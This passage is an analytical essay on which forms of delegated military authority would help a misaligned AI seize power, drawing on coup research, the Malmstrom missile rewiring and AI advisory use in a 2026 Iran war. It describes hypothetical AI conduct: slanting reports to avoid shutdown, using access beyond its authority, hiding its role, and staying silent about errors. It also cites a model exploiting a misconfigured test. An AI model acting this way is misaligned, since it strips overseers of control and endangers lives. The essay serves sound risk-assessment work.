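# Which kinds of delegated military authority would matter for an AI takeover

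## What does a military hand over when it gives an AI authority?

Armed forces pass authority to make decisions down a chain of command, with limits at each level on targets, places and times. Machines have held some of this authority for decades. For example, warships carry guns that, once the crew has switched them to automatic, shoot at incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Artificial intelligence (AI) greatly widens the range of decisions that a commander could delegate to a machine, from drafting a plan to running a fleet of drones for weeks. If one of these AI systems turned out to have aims of its own, which of its military permissions would help it take power, and which would hardly matter?

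A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A planning system that had learned in training to keep itself running, and slanted its reports so that nobody switched it off, would be misaligned, while a drone that crashes because of a faulty sensor is only broken. An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot reverse. Writers on AI risk often speak more loosely of "loss of control", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that they usually have in mind a takeover by capable, misaligned systems. The paper's own definition is wider because it treats control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which people can lose through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. An army whose supply software sends the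 wrong shells to the wrong port for a month has lost some control in this sense, but people can fix the problem and no AI has gained power from it.

The pressure of war is one likely reason a military would give important decisions to an AI system it might not fully understand. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) look at civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of direct war between great powers. They argue that a lack of time and resources may lead the warring sides to deploy AI in haste, and that long wars, which weaken institutions, may tempt them to replace people with AI in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system in such a role would have more information, power and autonomy to pursue hidden aims. They call this the most speculative part of their work, and say the effect could shrink or even reverse where AI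 assists people instead of replacing them and effective oversight stays in place.

### How an order reaches a weapon

A coastal command that guards a strait can serve as an example. The command and all its figures are invented. It has 400 single-use strike drones, which fly into their targets and explode, 200 reusable scout drones with cameras, and six air-defence batteries, each a group of missile launchers with a radar. Sixty staff officers plan and direct its operations, and 300 people fuel, load and repair the machines.

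Suppose a military unit has orders to stop hostile landing craft. Somebody or something must first *find* them. A scout drone films a group of vessels, and analysts compare the footage with what they know of the enemy's boats. An authorized officer must then *decide* whether these vessels are lawful targets and whether to attack them now. The staff *assign* the job, choosing how many strike drones to send, from which site and by what route. A launch crew *fires*. A scout drone then returns to *assess* the result, and the next search starts from its footage.

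These steps form an ordinary control loop, which Chin and colleagues describe as three functions that repeat until the goal is reached: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Finding and assessing are sensing, deciding and assigning are decision-making, and firing is the intervention. Armies divide the loop into smaller steps because different people have authority over them, and this division serves as a safeguard. For example, the analyst who identifies a boat cannot fire on it, and the launch crew does not choose the target.

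Chin and colleagues also distinguish higher-level goals from the lower-level ones that serve them. When one of these steps is delegated, the commander's goal of closing the strait to landing craft may stay the same. But an AI that assigns drones would set dozens of smaller goals every hour, such as watching one inlet and leaving another alone.

### Four kinds of authority

*Authority* is permission that an institution grants to make or carry out a class of decisions. It may come as a spoken order, written rules of engagement or, at a higher level, a policy such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. It is useful to distinguish four kinds because they transfer different amounts of the work just described.

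The most modest kind of delegation is *advisory use*, in which the AI answers or proposes, task by task, and a person decides and acts. A staff officer in the coastal command asks for three ways to cover the northern half of the strait with 40 scouts, picks the second and writes the order. A real example is GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's platform for generative AI, at least when staff use it for routine questions and drafts. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, places analytic tools at the foundation of current military AI. These tools gather data, detect patterns and recommend, while the operator's judgement remains "active, visible, and attributable".

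*Standing engagement authority* is permission to fire when preset conditions are met, without a new human decision. The coastal commander might set one air-defence battery to fire between dusk and dawn at anything approaching from the sea above a certain speed within a marked sector. The machine then determines whether a particular object meets those conditions, and therefore when the battery fires.

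*Persistent tasking* is permission to assign and reassign missions to many platforms over hours, days or weeks. A *platform* is a single vehicle, vessel, aircraft or launcher, with or without a crew. An AI with this authority might run all 200 scouts for a fortnight, choosing where each one flies, when it returns to refuel and which other drone takes its place. Persistent tasking doesn't have to include permission to fire, so an AI could hold very broad authority of this kind over unarmed machines.

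*Network-wide command access* is the ability to read, write and send orders across the systems through which a force is commanded. Suppose the coastal command installs an AI to keep its programs working together. The AI can then open the radar picture, correct the fuel and ammunition records, and pass messages that batteries and launch crews receive as orders. Its written permission may cover only fixing faults, but the category is defined by what the system can technically do, and the example of a missile base in Montana shows why.

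In practice, these kinds of authority overlap. A command could give one AI persistent tasking over the scouts and standing engagement authority over two batteries, and also let its officers consult the same model all day.

### What the "loop" measures

Public debate about military AI mostly uses a different scale, which places a person in, on or out of the loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits until a person approves the action. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

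The second part of Annett and Giordano's essay gives a finer version with five levels. At the first two, assistive and advisory AI, a person still makes the decision, though at the second the system begins to rank the options and frame the choice. At the third, the system carries out limited tasks under supervision. At the fourth, it selects and executes actions by itself within defined sets of missions, and people exercise their authority earlier, through design and authorisation. At the fifth, it directs its own actions across complex environments, and people are no longer involved at the moment of execution. For each level, Annett and Giordano list the effect on the operator's thinking, the operational risk and the kind of engagement people need to maintain. They argue that risk grows when this engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases.

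That is sensible for a single decision. But the five levels don't cover how many weapons are involved or how long the authority lasts, except in loose phrases about mission sets and complex environments. The in-on-out scale has the same gap. In the coastal command, for example, a single battery could be allowed to fire by itself for one night while an officer sits beside a switch that stops it. All 400 strike drones could be allowed to attack by themselves for a month under the same supervision. Both arrangements count as "on the loop", but a serious error in the first might destroy one aircraft and kill its crew, while one in the second could start a war.

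*Reach* (how much of the force an authority covers) and *duration* (how long it lasts) therefore need separate attention. Chin and colleagues give a general reason, drawing on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. A system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, and they count reaction time and reach as part of that capacity, alongside raw force. Their argument concerns control of any kind, from farming to government, and it carries over easily to an AI with a mission. An AI that can act in many places for a long time can recover from setbacks that would defeat one authorized to fire only a single shot.

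A military can closely supervise each of an AI's decisions and still barely supervise the pattern they form. Suppose an AI gives each of 200 scout drones a new mission six times a day, which makes 1,200 missions a day. If officers spend one minute on each, the reviews take 20 hours of work a day, which three people in shifts could manage. A human would then be in the loop for every mission. But a misaligned AI could do harm with unarmed scouts mostly through the pattern of missions, for instance by never giving a stretch of coast a second look. No officer approves that pattern, because each one sees only a drone, a route and a plausible reason for the mission.

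Advisory use can also have great reach. If all 60 staff officers put their questions to one model, it is consulted on most of what the command does, even though a person makes every decision. Whether this gives the model power depends on how much its advice changes those decisions. The loop scale doesn't measure this, because it records only that a person made the choice.

### Permission and the means to act

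*Access* is the technical ability to make something happen, with or without permission. In a well-run force, authority and access roughly match, so the difference is easy to miss. They did not match at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when the US Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service. The missiles carried nuclear warheads and could reach the Soviet Union from the base.

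Only the President could authorise a launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The equipment reinforced this rule. Hallsell (2021) writes in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* that engineers designed the system to require launch commands from two different control centres, each an underground room with a crew of two. Today's Minuteman III follows the same principle. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an Air Force officer who says that a launch needs two "launch votes" from separate crews, so one crew cannot launch by itself.

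In October 1962, however, Malmstrom had only one finished control centre. The head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to see whether all ten missiles of the first group could go on alert and to find a way to launch them. Andrus's airmen took the critical part of a second launch control unit and wired it into the finished centre. A double crew of four people in one room could then launch by turning four keys together. The first missile went on alert on the afternoon of 27 October, and the other nine followed within five days. A single centre could now launch missiles, which the designers had deliberately made impossible, although nobody at Malmstrom had gained any new permission to do so.

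Accounts differ on how improper this was. The case is best known from Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan writes that officers gave themselves an independent ability to launch, in serious violation of the safety rules, and that someone altered the evidence before a later investigation to keep higher authorities from learning of it. Hallsell, the wing's own historian, presents the rewiring as a response to an instruction from the top of Strategic Air Command and does not mention a cover-up. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, describes a different mechanism. In that account, airmen left the launch equipment and codes in the silo because there were no guards to escort them from separate storage, so one operator could have launched a missile. Hallsell is more specific about the hardware and indicates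 that a launch took four people. All three agree that the rush to readiness removed a physical barrier but did not change the President's formal monopoly.

Even with this new ability, the crew in the control centre depended on other people at the silos to make a launch possible. As a precaution, the Air Force had closed the silos' steel lids, disconnected them and locked them by hand. Before any launch, a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the explosive charges that blew the lid open, then get away quickly. Zuckert (1962), the Secretary of the Air Force, told President Kennedy in a letter of 26 October that the first three missiles needed about eight hours of preparation. He added that in an emergency the Air Force could waive the precautions and afterwards keep the missiles ready to launch within thirty minutes.

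The airmen did the rewiring to gain what Wiese calls "positive control", the assurance that missiles will launch when the President orders it. Until then, the President had authority over ten missiles that nobody could fire. In exchange, the airmen gave up some "nuclear surety", the assurance that missiles will not launch without such an order. They acted under great pressure and with a purpose that their superiors shared. The episode shows that access can grow as a by-product of making a force quicker, without anyone deciding to extend authority. But one improvised week in 1962 cannot show how often this happens, and the people involved were loyal officers.

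The same could happen with software, and be harder to notice. Suppose the coastal command brings in an AI to advise on repairs, and the quickest way to install it is through an existing account that can also change the strike drones' launch schedule. The AI would then have access to the schedule, though it is authorized only to advise on repairs. A conscientious human adviser with that account would leave the schedule alone, but a misaligned AI might do so only while it suited its aims. An estimate of the harm it could do therefore has to start from what the account gives it access to. Authority still matters a good deal, because people will usually carry out an order without checking it if the sender has the right to issue it.

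An AI could also have more authority than practical control. If the command gave an AI full authority over all 400 strike drones, the AI would still depend on the 300 people who fuel, load and repair them, much as the Malmstrom launch crew depended on the men at the silo lids. If those people stopped work, the AI could use the drones that were already fuelled and loaded, but after that its orders would have no effect.

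## What would a takeover need from armed force, and what would delegation add?

Every ruler who has relied on armed force has depended on people like the coastal command's 300 ground crew. Soldiers have to march, clerks have to pay them, mechanics have to keep the trucks running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, starts from the point that even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, and that this need spreads power through a society. AI that could fight, administer and repair without people would remove that need.

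They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they judged this to be far beyond existing systems. They describe four ways to use such AI for a military coup. A head of state could have the machines put presidential orders above the law, and then order them to take the capital. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, so that the machines pass every test but obey someone outside the chain of command. An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of the military's machines and take over others. Or someone could have AI secretly design and build a new force in automated factories, with no workers to report it.

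Only the secret factory works against a military that has not widely deployed autonomous systems. The other three routes turn a country's own machines against it, so they become more dangerous as the military delegates more. The machines don't have to make up the whole force. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

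### Which steps work without a human plotter?

The argument is about human plotters, and misaligned AI appears in it mainly as a complication. An ambitious person might stage a successful coup using systems that developers had unknowingly failed to align, and could then lose power to those systems. But some steps of the argument also apply to an AI acting for itself.

The loss of human refusal applies fully to an AI takeover, because a drone without a pilot has no one aboard or at the controls to refuse an illegal order, whether it comes from a president or from the software. A misaligned AI that behaved well in tests and pursued its own aims later would look much like a secretly loyal one from outside, but it might be harder to catch. Forethought recommends that auditors search the training data, the code and the history of changes to it, because inserting a loyalty may require unusual techniques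 that leave traces there. A goal that arose by accident in training would leave no trace of tampering.

The president's route would be harder for an AI to follow because it depends on holding an office. As formal head of the armed forces, a president has a respectable reason to demand that military machines obey. An AI has no such office, so it would have to act through people who do, by persuading them or by sending orders in their names. It would also be harder to coordinate the timing. Machines loyal to one person can wait for that person's signal, whereas copies of a misaligned model would need goals similar enough to cooperate and would have to agree secretly on when to act. This would be harder still if the military bought its models from several suppliers.

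The aftermath would also be different. A general who seizes power inherits a working country, because most people need wages and electricity and go back to their jobs whoever governs. An AI that ruled from behind a human front could perhaps rely on people to do the same. If it took power openly, it might face strikes and sabotage from people who would have put up with a general. It would then need enough machines to replace the strikers, or enough force to make them work.

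### What decides a coup

Coups are the best-documented cases of people taking over a state with part of its own armed force. *Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. The book defines a coup attempt as an explicit action by some part of the military, police or security forces that aims to overthrow the government. An attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different (both definitions quoted in Anderson, 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

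By that standard, 238 of the 471 attempts succeeded, or about half. The leaders' rank made a large difference. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, reports that Singh found success rates of almost 70% for attempts led by generals, just over 40% for those led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and under 30% for those led by junior officers and ordinary soldiers.

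Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar gap in a separate dataset of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, in which success meant holding power for ten days. They sorted the leaders by political position instead of rank. Officers who already belonged to the governing elite, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of ruling juntas, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for all other officers. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt falls into both groups. The 1952 coup he led as a colonel counts as an outsiders' coup, even though a general took part. His 1954 move against that general counts as an elite coup, because by then he sat in the junta.

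Singh explains the gap by treating a coup as a *coordination game*, rather than by pointing to the larger number of troops that senior officers command. In such a game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to a passage from the book quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. In the first hours, many officers are neither plotters nor determined opponents. They don't want to fire on their own army or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do.

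Singh models this with a standard game called the battle of the sexes, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. The two players prefer different outcomes, but both would rather end up together than apart. Suppose an officer who supports the government gets two points for staying loyal alongside colleagues, one point for joining the coup alongside them, and nothing for being on the opposite side. If *p* is the probability that the colleagues join the coup, then joining is worth *p* points on average and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*). Joining is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. The points are arbitrary, but the example shows how an officer who dislikes a coup may still join it. Each officer who joins raises the next one's estimate of *p*. Generals have an advantage because people tend to believe them when they announce that the army is on their side.

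Singh's interviews with Ghanaian officers support this theory. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They cited self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, both of which gave them reason to join the likely winner. The theory also explains why plotters rush to the radio station and why coups usually involve little bloodshed. Edward Luttwak's work is the best-known statement of the rival view that coups resemble battles, but even he comes close to this theory in the preface to a revised edition of *Coup d'État*. He writes that a coup needs guns "as an aid to persuasion" and rarely succeeds if the plotters use them much.

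The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how plotters with superior force can fail when they doubt that their troops will obey. The high-level officers all supported the coup, and the plotters had much more power than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, then president of the Russian republic. But Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were leaving them in great numbers. Orbach recounts that the plotters, by then almost certain that their troops would disobey, cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

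Reviewers have found weak points in the theory. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's *Seizing Power*, observes that the statistical support rests on only two correlates of success, rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Higher rank might simply bring more military strength. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Orbach doubts that ideology matters as little as Singh thinks. In July 1944, both the plotters against Hitler and their opponents assumed that German soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, a revolt by junior officers was doomed once the emperor ordered the army to put it down. Expectations still seem to matter a great deal, but soldiers won't turn against some leaders, even for a side that seems to be winning.

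### Weapons without command

The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 is close to a case of weapons without command. In Hale's account, the rebels had fighter jets, helicopter gunships, tanks and the support of a major air base. Prosecutors later charged 99 of the country's 356 generals and admirals, though not all of them were necessarily guilty. But the rebels lacked the support of the very top of the hierarchy. They seized the Chief of the General Staff, Hulusi Akar, at gunpoint and asked him to sign their declaration and read it out on television. He refused, so they forced a newsreader to read a statement that named none of the coup's leaders.

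From then on, people kept failing to do what the plan required. The commander of the First Army in Istanbul stayed loyal and denounced the coup on television. Some soldiers in an Istanbul street went back to barracks when a retired brigadier told them this general had ordered it. Many conscripts fired into the air instead of at the crowds. The soldier assigned to guide missiles onto government buildings changed sides. By morning the tank crews were surrendering to the police.

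Other factors complicate the evidence from this coup attempt. A helicopter pilot had warned the intelligence service that afternoon, so the rebels had to start hours early. They also failed to catch President Erdoğan, who called people into the streets by phone during a live television interview. But several of these failures had a common cause, which was that the plotters needed people to operate every weapon. Any of those people could refuse, and to recruit enough of them the plotters had to share their secret so widely that it reached the pilot who gave it away.

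For human plotters, command seems more useful than weapons. An officer whom soldiers accept as their commander gets both the weapons and the people who operate them, but rebels who hold only the weapons still have to win those people over. Similarly, an AI in a mostly human force could gain more from being able to send orders that soldiers take as genuine than from directly controlling a few dozen machines.

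Automation could reverse this. Singh rejects the comparison between coups and battles because the people on both sides of a coup belong to the same country and would rather rule it than ruin it in a civil war. An AI with enough crewless weapons would not have this restraint unless its developers had managed to instil it. Its conflict with the rest of the army would be much more like a battle, in which numbers, speed and ammunition count. The more crews a military replaces, the less an AI needs anyone to believe in its orders and the more it gains from controlling the weapons directly.

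Orbach's German and Japanese examples also suggest that officers who would follow a successful general might refuse to follow a machine, even if it seemed certain to win. A misaligned AI would therefore have good reason to hide its part in events until refusals no longer mattered. This is an inference from human coups, since no AI has attempted one.

### Six tests for an authority

The history of coups suggests six questions to ask about any authority that a military might give to an AI.

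*Who starts the use of force?* The Turkish rebels planned to act in the early hours of the morning and were badly hurt by having to start the evening before. An AI that may fire only when an enemy missile arrives can't wait until people are weakest, because the enemy chooses the moment.

A takeover needs force in particular places, against particular people or units, so it matters how freely a weapon system can choose its targets. A gun that can fire only at fast objects approaching from the sea can't threaten a ministry or a barracks.

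*How many units does it cover?* Hale cites Luttwak's rule that plotters must immobilise any mobile forces outside the plot, or make sure they are too far away to intervene. The number of units left with people who could resist therefore matters as well as the number the AI controls. If the coastal command gives an AI two of its six air-defence batteries, people keep four, and their lead over the AI falls by four batteries, from six to two.

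*How long does the authority last without renewal?* A week in power counts as success in Singh's data, whereas a takeover by definition can't be reversed. Long-lasting authority helps an AI keep what it has seized. It also makes the AI more dangerous beforehand, because an AI that has authority for a year can wait for a better moment to act than one that must renew its permission every day.

*How much human labour does it need?* Everyone whose work the AI depends on can refuse or tell somebody, whether they fire the machines or fuel and repair them. How soon the machines would stop working without them also matters, since a machine that needs maintenance once a month can do a lot of damage in between.

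*Recall time* is the time between people deciding to withdraw an authority and its having no further effect. If the coastal commander cancels a mission while drones are in flight, the recall isn't complete until every drone has landed, crashed or received the new order. Recall time doesn't include the hours or weeks people take to notice a problem. Forethought proposes a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, controlled by humans and hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on how the AI has learned to behave.

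The table gives two contrasting answers to each question, using the coastal command as an example.

| Test | Little for a misaligned AI to use | Much more for it to use |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the use of force? | An incoming missile triggers the battery | The AI decides when to launch a strike |
| How freely does it choose targets? | Fast objects in one marked sector | Anything it classes as hostile along the whole coast |
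| How many units does it cover? | One battery | Six batteries and 400 strike drones |
| How long does it last without renewal? | One night | Until further notice |
| How much human labour does it need? | A crew prepares each drone by hand before launch | Automatic launchers keep hundreds of drones ready for weeks |
| How fast can people withdraw it? | An officer beside the battery switches it off in seconds | The drones are in the air and out of radio contact |

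One tight limit can cancel several loose ones, so the answers shouldn't be added up like points. Authority over all 400 strike drones for a month would give an AI little if each launch needed a crew that had its own orders and knew what to expect. But a reassuring answer to the first question isn't enough to rule out concern about an authority. Unarmed scouts never start the use of force, but their footage helps officers decide whether to start it. The first question therefore has to include force that an AI could lead other people to use.

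The answers should describe what the equipment allows as well as what the orders permit, as the rewired missiles at Malmstrom showed. A commander may intend an authority to last one night, but if the account behind it doesn't close automatically, the authority lasts until somebody remembers to close the account.

### Would a capable AI need to be given anything?

*Leverage* is what an authority adds to an AI's ability to seize or keep power, beyond what it could do without it. In principle, one could measure it as a difference between two probabilities:

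leverage = P(takeover with the authority) − P(takeover without it)

Nobody can put reliable numbers into this formula, but it shows which comparison matters. An authority can look frightening and still add almost nothing to the chance of a takeover, either because the AI is too weak to exploit it or because the AI could take over without it.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes a strong case that a capable AI could take over without being delegated military authority. Karnofsky assumes AI systems that can do roughly anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the developer of the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year on the computing power used to train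 it. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

Such a population of AIs could earn money through research and trading. It could persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting property and servers on its behalf, or exploit security holes so that a company's machines seemed to work normally while serving the AIs. It could then develop weapons from a safe base and build the factories to make them. Karnofsky expects AI to end up operating military drones and aircraft by default, but doesn't think the danger depends on it. Forethought's secret factory is a later version of the same idea, with a human plotter in charge. Keeping AI out of the armed forces also wouldn't deny it weapons, because a civilian robot can pick up a gun.

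AI systems have already gained access that nobody meant to give them. OpenAI's o1 system card (September 2024) describes a hacking test in which the model used a misconfigured part of the test setup to reach the answer in a way the testers had not intended.

The objection is right that a takeover doesn't strictly require military authority, but the route without it is long. Karnofsky admits that if the AIs' intentions became obvious early, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would have to find helpers, money and a secure base before that happened. Delegated authority could remove several of these steps. Karnofsky writes that AIs already operating many drones and other military equipment might find it "pretty straightforward" to defend a piece of territory, or could bargain with a government for its help.

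Suppose a takeover takes five independent steps, and some military authority makes three of them unnecessary. An AI with a 50% chance of completing each step would succeed about 3% of the time without the authority (0.5⁵) and 25% of the time with it. With a 95% chance at each step, its overall chance would rise from 77% to 90%, and with a 5% chance, from almost zero to 0.25%. The figures are invented and real steps aren't independent, but delegation probably does add most for AI that is capable but not overwhelmingly so. Developers are likely to build such systems before they build anything stronger.

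Authority also makes preparations for a takeover less conspicuous. Forethought argues that anyone who tried to build a private army today would be noticed and stopped long before the army could challenge a national military. A private group that bought explosives, moved hundreds of drones towards the capital and asked for better radio links would attract attention, but a supply and planning AI inside the coastal command could do all of this as part of its job. In Cold Takes' main scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves while their numbers and their role in the economy grow. Waiting like this could be especially effective in an armed force, because commanders tend to give more responsibility to whatever has served them reliably.

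War could provide even better cover. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that when many different AI systems and people interact in a conflict, it may become hard to notice that something is going wrong, identify the system responsible and intervene. This is also speculative, and they note that AI-based monitoring could improve visibility instead. All of their routes to loss of control assume that the warring side can obtain highly capable AI.

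Stolen access also lacks the trust that comes with authority, and the coup evidence suggests that this trust is important. If a hacker changes a launch schedule, the crew may ring headquarters because the new times look odd, but they have little reason to do so if the change comes from the system that has set the schedule for the past year. An AI without authority could try to imitate a trusted sender, but it would have to keep up the deception, and one phone call might expose it.

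However, a military might watch its AI more closely than a company watches its own. It could restrict the network, keep detailed logs and have officers check the results. A misaligned AI might then find an ordinary commercial data centre a better place to begin. Military authority could even lower the AI's chances of a takeover, but only if supervision grew as fast as the authority. Supervision can easily fall behind, as it did with the scout drones, where officers approved every mission but nobody reviewed the pattern across missions.

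For the most capable AI that Karnofsky and Forethought imagine, a ban on military delegation would be a modest obstacle. Safety would depend mainly on whether developers had aligned the AI and could keep it under their control. For less capable systems, the ban could determine whether a takeover was feasible.

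## Can an AI that only gives advice steer the use of force?

Advisory AI spread through the US armed forces within months. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025, and Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports 1.5 million users after six months. A senior official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, said that by September 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. When the second Trump administration took office, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cites another official for a higher user count than Harper's. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but both exceed half of the workforce.

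Most of this is office work. Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A misaligned model could put a misleading figure in such a report, which might matter because Congress can restrict what the military does with AI. But the model would not command any units or be able to start an attack, and it would need a person to carry out any action. Adding another million users who ask it about travel claims would not give it the power to act on its own.

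Some military AI now performs tasks as well as answering questions. Harper reports that by April 2026 the Pentagon's workforce had used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 *agents*, AI programs that carry out a series of steps for a user, such as running the same search every morning. The Pentagon also plans to put the most capable commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of agents for battle management and targeting. The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. It adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

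By that description, Agent Network is advisory. But unlike a chatbot, it doesn't wait for questions. An agent that monitors intelligence feeds all day can slant its answers, as a chatbot can, but it also influences which questions come up, because a commander is unlikely to ask about a convoy the agent never mentioned.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes an intelligence security official who is enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but says tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The official expects that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network and was talking about agents across the whole department, so these remarks are not evidence that the targeting agents in particular lack supervision.

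### Maven and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented case of large-scale AI advice in combat. The main American system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

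*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance while officers planned the campaign. The AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. Maven therefore helped with the finding and assessing steps of the coastal command's loop, and it prepared the decision. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Anthropic's language model Claude provided an additional layer of reasoning inside Maven.

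People still had to approve each target. In the usual procedure, somebody nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, normally a three-star general or admiral, signs off. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

On the first morning of the Iran war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures. The building had once been part of a naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area there from 2017.

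Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. O'Connor summarises press reports citing US officials that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and the official would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Central Command created the coordinates from old information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. That could be true whether or not the coordinates passed through Maven.

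The most damaging account comes from CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, who say that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If so, the officers ignored a computer's warnings rather than trusting a computer too much.

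Stale data and hurried commanders are the best-supported explanation. AI may have contributed by making it possible to prepare so many targets so quickly, but there is no public proof that it chose the school or that its advice was decisive. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted an investigation in April, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by late November.

The Minab strike shows that a false description of a building can pass through several layers of human approval and lead to a missile strike. Nobody has suggested that Maven was misaligned, but a misaligned adviser could get the same result without inventing an error, by noticing an old one and not reporting it. Investigators would find it very hard to tell this from ordinary neglect.

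### How long did anyone look?

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because teams can work in parallel. If there were 20 teams, each team would handle about 50 targets in a day and could spend about 29 minutes on each target.

The rate of strikes alone doesn't show how much anyone checked the targets. Brennan's total for the campaign is more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, the same 20 teams would have about 84 minutes per target. But the number of teams is invented, and the reviewers could have started long before the first strike. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. If 2,000 of those hours went into the first 1,000 targets, each received an average of two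 hours of attention.

Other evidence does suggest the checks were limited. The Post's sources said that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the analysts, and that older targets may not have been reviewed again. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target.

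What reviewers look at in the time they have also matters. Half an hour reading a file that an AI assembled could be less useful than five minutes with a recent photograph from another source. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start". The play area at Minab was visible to anyone with an internet connection, but reviewers had to look outside the target file to see it.

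### Do people follow a machine's advice?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a different answer. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Either could determine how much influence an AI military adviser has.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The study varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong. This made eight groups, and a ninth received no advice. Comparing each person's answers before and after the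 advice showed whose mind it had changed.

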